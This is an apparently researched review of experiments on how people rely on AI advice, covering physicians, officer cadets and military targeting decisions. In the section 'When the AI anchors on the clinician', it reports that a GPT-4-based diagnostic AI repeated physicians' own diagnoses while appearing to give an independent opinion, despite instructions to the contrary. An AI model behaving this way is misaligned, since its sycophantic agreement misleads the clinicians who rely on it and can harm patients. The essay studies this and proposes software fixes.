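Wang and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the first source. But people who simply used whatever was new to them might have behaved the same way, since a summary adds little after the reviews, while reviews add detail after a summary. The study does suggest that people underestimate the AI's influence. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16 percent of cases, but it moved their ratings more in about 28 percent. They were shopping for a hypothetical friend, so the result may not hold for decisions with higher stakes.

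### Anchoring on one's own answer

Asking people for an initial judgment may anchor them on that judgment instead of on the AI's recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs of this in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with their initial judgment, people kept their own answer 66 percent of the time if the AI was right and 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

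People don't always stick to their first judgment. The ear specialists and trainees studied by Yi and colleagues mostly switched to a more accurate AI's diagnosis when it differed from their own, although professors did so less often (66 percent of the time) than senior residents (84 percent). After a three-month gap, they may no longer have felt committed to their first diagnoses.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, compared early and late use of AI in a randomised trial of 70 US physicians. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised for diagnosis. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other answered using conventional resources such as search engines, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and reconsidered. Graders who didn't know which group an answer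 came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who consulted the AI first and those who consulted it second both did significantly better than physicians using conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). However, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's treatment.

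This result is compatible with Yan's. The trial included no deliberately misleading advice, and the AI alone scored higher than physicians working without it, so physicians had more to gain from its influence. Those who consulted the AI second may have held on to weaker answers, or they may have received worse advice.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but they noticed in the transcripts that it didn't seem to do so. They sampled 29 cases from each group and checked how often the AI's own list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48 percent of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, but in only 3 percent when it had not and the researchers compared its list with another physician's answers to the same case. For recommended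 next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

The researchers connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may arise because developers train the models on people's ratings of their answers. If a physician enters a wrong diagnosis, the AI could repeat it in what looks like an independent opinion. Even if her diagnoses are reasonable, repeating them leaves less room for new ones. The AI offered five diagnoses, so if three were hers, only two could be new.

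The sample was small and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the transcripts, but a difference between 14 cases and one is unlikely to be due to chance. The problem is easier to fix than a physician's attachment to her own answer. Telling the AI to ignore her answers evidently isn't enough, but software could send it the case without her answers, save its diagnoses, and reveal them once she has recorded hers.

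### Keeping the two judgments apart

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which nobody has to respond to AI advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority answer is used. The researchers simulated this procedure, rather than testing it with new participants, by combining answers that people in the ten datasets had given without AI. They then compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice.

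The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people defending their own initial judgments.

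The procedure increased accuracy even though it let through more of the AI's mistakes, because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases overall. The second person never saw the AI's wrong answers, so anchoring can't explain why that person agreed with them. Some cases mislead both people and machines, and hiding the recommendation doesn't prevent those errors.

The procedure depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In a further comparison, it did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 conditions, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified only 51 percent of the time. It also requires a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. The people who received AI advice had no such help, so part of the improvement may come from the extra person rather than from withholding the recommendation. A fairer test would let people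 with AI advice call in a second person equally often.

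## Military and intelligence decisions

Most experiments on AI advice involved online workers, students or doctors who judged past or invented cases. Military officers, by contrast, train for the decisions they make, and an officer who approves an air strike on an AI system's advice may kill civilians if the advice is wrong. Either difference could make officers more careful with AI recommendations. In the few experiments with military participants, people followed AI advice less readily than many critics of military AI had feared. But those experiments gave participants only one recommendation, so the case for showing commanders alternatives is based mostly on argument.

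### An AI that offers options

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that AI should generate options for commanders instead of recommending one. When there is time, the software would set out the pros and cons of several courses of action and leave the choice to people. It could also remind troops of the rules for opening fire or prompt commanders to question their assumptions. French and Lindsay insist the software must never offer only one course, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority".

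Their first concern is automation bias. They describe a flight-simulator experiment from the 1990s in which people with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97 percent of them. In a smaller NASA experiment, a checklist suggested shutting down the less damaged of two engines. Three-quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist.

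Neither experiment tested whether showing alternatives reduces anchoring. The first measured omission errors, which a list of options wouldn't prevent if the problem was missing from the list. The second shows that a single automated suggestion can mislead trained crews, but not that three suggestions would have helped.

French and Lindsay have other reasons for their proposal. Soldiers under stress may believe they have only two choices when they have more, and a list could show them the others. Officers who leave decisions to software may lose the ability to make ethical judgments themselves. Responsibility for a death is also harder to assign if the software offered one target and a person merely approved it.

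Their most famous example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter jet and that nobody in the command crew disagreed. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the same disaster as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, writing that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it. The accounts conflict, so the disaster is poor evidence for either too much or too little trust in machines.

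### What the list leaves out

Showing a commander several options helps only if they include a good one. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns that AI systems can determine which options reach a commander. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In a triage trap, the software has already filtered out the other targets, and the commander can only approve or reject what is left.

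Talbert, too, wants software to show competing hypotheses and alternative targets. He doesn't discuss French and Lindsay, but his argument also applies to their option generator, because whoever designs it decides which options a commander is unlikely to consider. People rarely look beyond a list they have been given, as Cresswell and colleagues found in their photograph experiment.

In medicine, designers can test a list of suggested diagnoses on past patients and estimate how often it omits the right one. That is harder in war, because the enemy tries to defeat the software. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A man playing a target lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system then ranked the footage of him below closer matches from other cameras. An analyst found him later by rewinding the footage and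 recognising his uneven walk. Showing the analyst the system's top five matches instead of one might not have helped, since the right footage could have ranked below all of them. Having analysts check a random sample of what the system discarded would be more useful, because it would at least show how often the system misses something important.

A list of targets can also leave out the option of not attacking. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) treats this as the more serious danger. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, notes that the laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but don't require it. He imagines a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. With so many more targets available, commanders might attack many that they would once have left alone. He acknowledges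 that the argument is theoretical. If he is right, giving a commander more targets to choose from would not weaken the pull towards attacking, and an option generator would have to list holding fire as well.

Talbert also proposes that software hide the AI's confidence until an analyst has recorded an initial judgment, but the analyst would still see the recommendation from the start and could anchor on it. Hiding only the confidence might do harm, because the online workers who predicted students' results rejected somewhat more of the AI's wrong predictions when they could see that its confidence was low. Hiding the recommendation as well, as Yan did in the experiment with trainee teachers, would be better.

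### West Point cadets and members of the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants decided whether planes belonged to their own country or an enemy by checking the wings and tail. After five practice planes with feedback, they judged ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. For most of these planes, they gave an initial judgment, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

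The main analysis covers AI advice on the five easier planes, where people could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of trials with wrong advice (statistical estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

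Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, perhaps partly because they were better at the task. With two possible answers, the public's practice score of 52 percent is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing should follow any adviser she believes is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues still found a clear difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice planes give only a rough measure of skill.

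Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful because their analysis, which they describe as covering cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, seems to include cases in which it didn't. The cadets judged 2,360 planes and had AI advice on about 44 percent of them. Half of the planes with advice were easy, which makes about 520, and the analysis includes 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about 260 of these cases.

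If the other cases are included, a cadet who identified a plane correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer counts as having rejected correct advice. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516 cases, and the cadets did not switch in 229 of those. If their first answers were right as often as in practice, they had no reason to switch in about 199 of the 258. That leaves about 59 cases where the AI could have corrected a mistake, and the cadets rejected its advice in about 30 of them, or about half. The same calculation for the public gives about 80 percent.

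These figures are rough because practice had no time limit and people were probably less accurate under pressure. But they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at rejecting wrong advice.

The cadets switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of the time) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference (6.5 and 6.1 percent). The effect of the testing description looks like deliberate deference, since anchoring alone would not depend on how well tested the adviser was. The descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right, but the cadets couldn't have known that.

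Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering. To find out whether training helps, researchers would have to compare trained cadets with similar untrained ones.

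### Labels that officer cadets ignored

In another experiment, AI output made no detectable difference. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short videos each (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In each video, a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after a positive identification of hostile intent. Some videos had labels like those from an object-recognition AI, and some of those labels were wrong.

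The labels did not significantly affect how often cadets made the correct decision, whether the labels were right or wrong. The researchers suggest that cadets relied on what they saw themselves, or that they ignored the labels because the instructions warned that the labels could be wrong.

In the clearer version of one set of videos, the statistical results imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he had a camera. The correct decision was not to shoot a man with a camera, so they must have shot him in most of those videos. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, but labels made no measurable difference. If cadets saw the correct label and shot anyway, they relied on it too little, with potentially fatal results.

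However, the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. For one set of videos, the confidence interval for the effect of correct labels runs from reducing the odds of a correct decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them. The analysis also averaged the effect of labels over rifles and cameras, so it could have missed a benefit that occurred only with cameras. And a label such as "vehicle" describes what is on the screen without recommending a shot, so it is closer to Miller's idea of providing evidence without a recommendation than to the targeting advice that worries French and Lindsay.

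### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest of these studies, with two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It used a close replica of a real AI system for military targeting. The abstract, reproduced in full in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion.

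*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, sets out a plan for military personnel to assess simulated targets using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. Describing what appears to be the same research, Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. The gap was widest when collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky does not report the size of these differences, and he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

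The finding challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI proposes, but it doesn't show that the AI had no influence on them. For example, 30 percent of officers might approve a strike after reading only the raw intelligence, 50 percent after an AI recommends it and 60 percent after a human analyst recommends it. These officers would trust the AI less than the analyst, but its recommendation would still have raised approval by 20 percentage points. To measure that effect, the researchers would need a group that saw the intelligence without any recommendation, and Shereshevsky mentions no such group.

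The comparison between AI and human advice also can't show whether the officers trusted the AI too little, because that depends on how often its targets were correct. If human analysts are more reliable, preferring their advice is sensible. For the same reason, explanations that lead people to approve more of the strikes an AI recommends aren't obviously an improvement.

### How high stakes can produce under-reliance

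An officer who wants to minimise expected harm should approve a strike only if she is sure enough that the target is lawful. How sure depends on the harm that each mistake would do:

required probability = harm of a wrong strike / (harm of a wrong strike + harm of sparing a real target)

If a wrong strike is 1.5 times as bad as sparing a real target, a decision-maker should require at least a 60 percent probability (1.5 / 2.5) that the target is real before striking. If many civilians live nearby and a wrong strike is four times as bad, she should require 80 percent. In signal detection theory, the greater harm of a wrong strike raises her evidence threshold.

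Now suppose a human analyst's report makes her 90 percent sure and an AI's recommendation makes her 75 percent sure. At low stakes she approves both strikes, because both figures are above 60 percent. At high stakes she approves only the human analyst's, even though her trust in the AI hasn't changed. This would produce the pattern in the Israeli results without any special fear of machines in dangerous situations. It could also explain why more detail closed the gap. If the details made her 85 percent sure of the AI's target, she would approve that strike too.

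Whether she under-relies on the AI depends on its accuracy. If 75 percent of its targets are lawful, she is right to reject them when the stakes are high. If 95 percent are lawful, she rejects good advice because she underestimates the AI's accuracy. This mistake affects only her high-stakes decisions, because at low stakes she would have approved the strikes anyway, including the wrong ones. The same officer can therefore over-rely on an AI in minor decisions and under-rely on it in major ones.

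High stakes should make an officer slower to accept an AI's recommendation to attack but quicker to accept its warning that civilians are present. French and Lindsay would use AI partly for such warnings, and if this reasoning is correct, officers may accept them more readily than recommended targets. Experiments that measure only how often people approve strikes can't detect whether high stakes make people quicker to accept warnings.

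High stakes can also make people more likely to defer to AI. Dobos and colleagues describe moral buffering, in which someone defers to software to share the blame if things go wrong. That motive should be stronger when a mistake would be terrible. Their experiment found no sign of moral buffering, but none of its participants had to live with having killed someone.

### What the experiments leave out

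When survey participants reject a strike, no enemy escapes, no soldier dies, and no superior asks for an explanation. Participants also know that researchers are watching how responsibly they behave. Both conditions could make them look more sceptical of AI than they would be on duty.

Accounts of real operations are contested. Talbert cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes targets in Gaza, spent little time reviewing each one. A commenter on Schneier's post quotes a passage from the Israeli study about reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Approvals that fast would be hard to reconcile with strong algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are likely incorrect. They attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

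If commanders decide how confident the system must be, an operator who approves a doubtful target may simply be following orders. Better displays would not solve that problem. Talbert similarly blames institutions that reward speed and punish hesitation. He calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres, because a person who accepts it stops evaluating the target and only confirms that the system has done so.

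Repeated use of a reliable system may also increase over-reliance. An operator who reviews hundreds of proposals from a system that is nearly always right has less reason to check each one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Each cadet received AI advice on only four or five planes on average, and about half of that advice was wrong. A short experiment with frequent AI mistakes could therefore underestimate over-reliance on a good system, although it could also overestimate the harm, since a good system makes fewer mistakes.

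### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

Intelligence analysts have a method for considering alternatives, called analysis of competing hypotheses, that is much older than current AI systems. An analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, she rates how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Then she adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

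The method should make it harder to settle on the first explanation that fits, because the analyst has to test each piece of evidence against all the other explanations too. But ignoring the positive ratings can lead her to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that a fire destroys an army depot, and she produces this matrix.

| Evidence | Sabotage | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Guards saw strangers near the depot | 2 | 0 |
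| Rebels had threatened to attack it | 2 | 0 |
| A rebel unit was camped nearby | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has claimed responsibility | −1 | 0 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | 0 |

The method ranks an accident first, although most of the evidence points to sabotage. Under Bayes' rule, the supporting evidence would count too. If each of the first three clues is three times as likely after sabotage as after an accident, and the rebels' silence is half as likely, the four clues favour sabotage by 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5, or 13.5 to 1, as long as they are independent. The method also gives the analyst no way to account for how common accidents and sabotage are.

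After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure on Iraq, a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, but there is little good evidence that it works. In a 2008 experiment, it reduced confirmation bias among people who were not analysts, but not among analysts.

In a later randomised experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the chance that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and what share of its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language. Half had just learned the technique and had to use it, while the rest could work however they liked.

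The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which clues were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the other group. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should add up to 100 percent, and the analysts who used the technique were also less consistent in this respect. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts helped much more, reducing the average error by 61 percent.

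This is discouraging for the technique but less so for showing alternatives in general. The analysts were given all four hypotheses, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method helps people think of new ones. They also had no AI recommendation or other initial answer to anchor on. The method's poor results may come from its scoring rule, which doesn't count supporting evidence. Le and colleagues also showed people the evidence for and against every hypothesis but did count supporting evidence, and their participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions of house prices.

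A doctoral dissertation comes closest to testing whether alternatives help military analysts. It compared alternative scenarios, adversarial questioning and probability aids among 156 participants doing AI-assisted cyber-intelligence work, but its results are unverified. A stronger test would give trained analysts the same AI assessment, either alone or beside a rival hypothesis, and include a group that received no assessment. The assessment would be right in some cases and wrong in others. To address Talbert's objection, both the assessment and the rival hypothesis would have to be wrong in some cases, so that analysts could succeed only by thinking of an explanation the software had left out.
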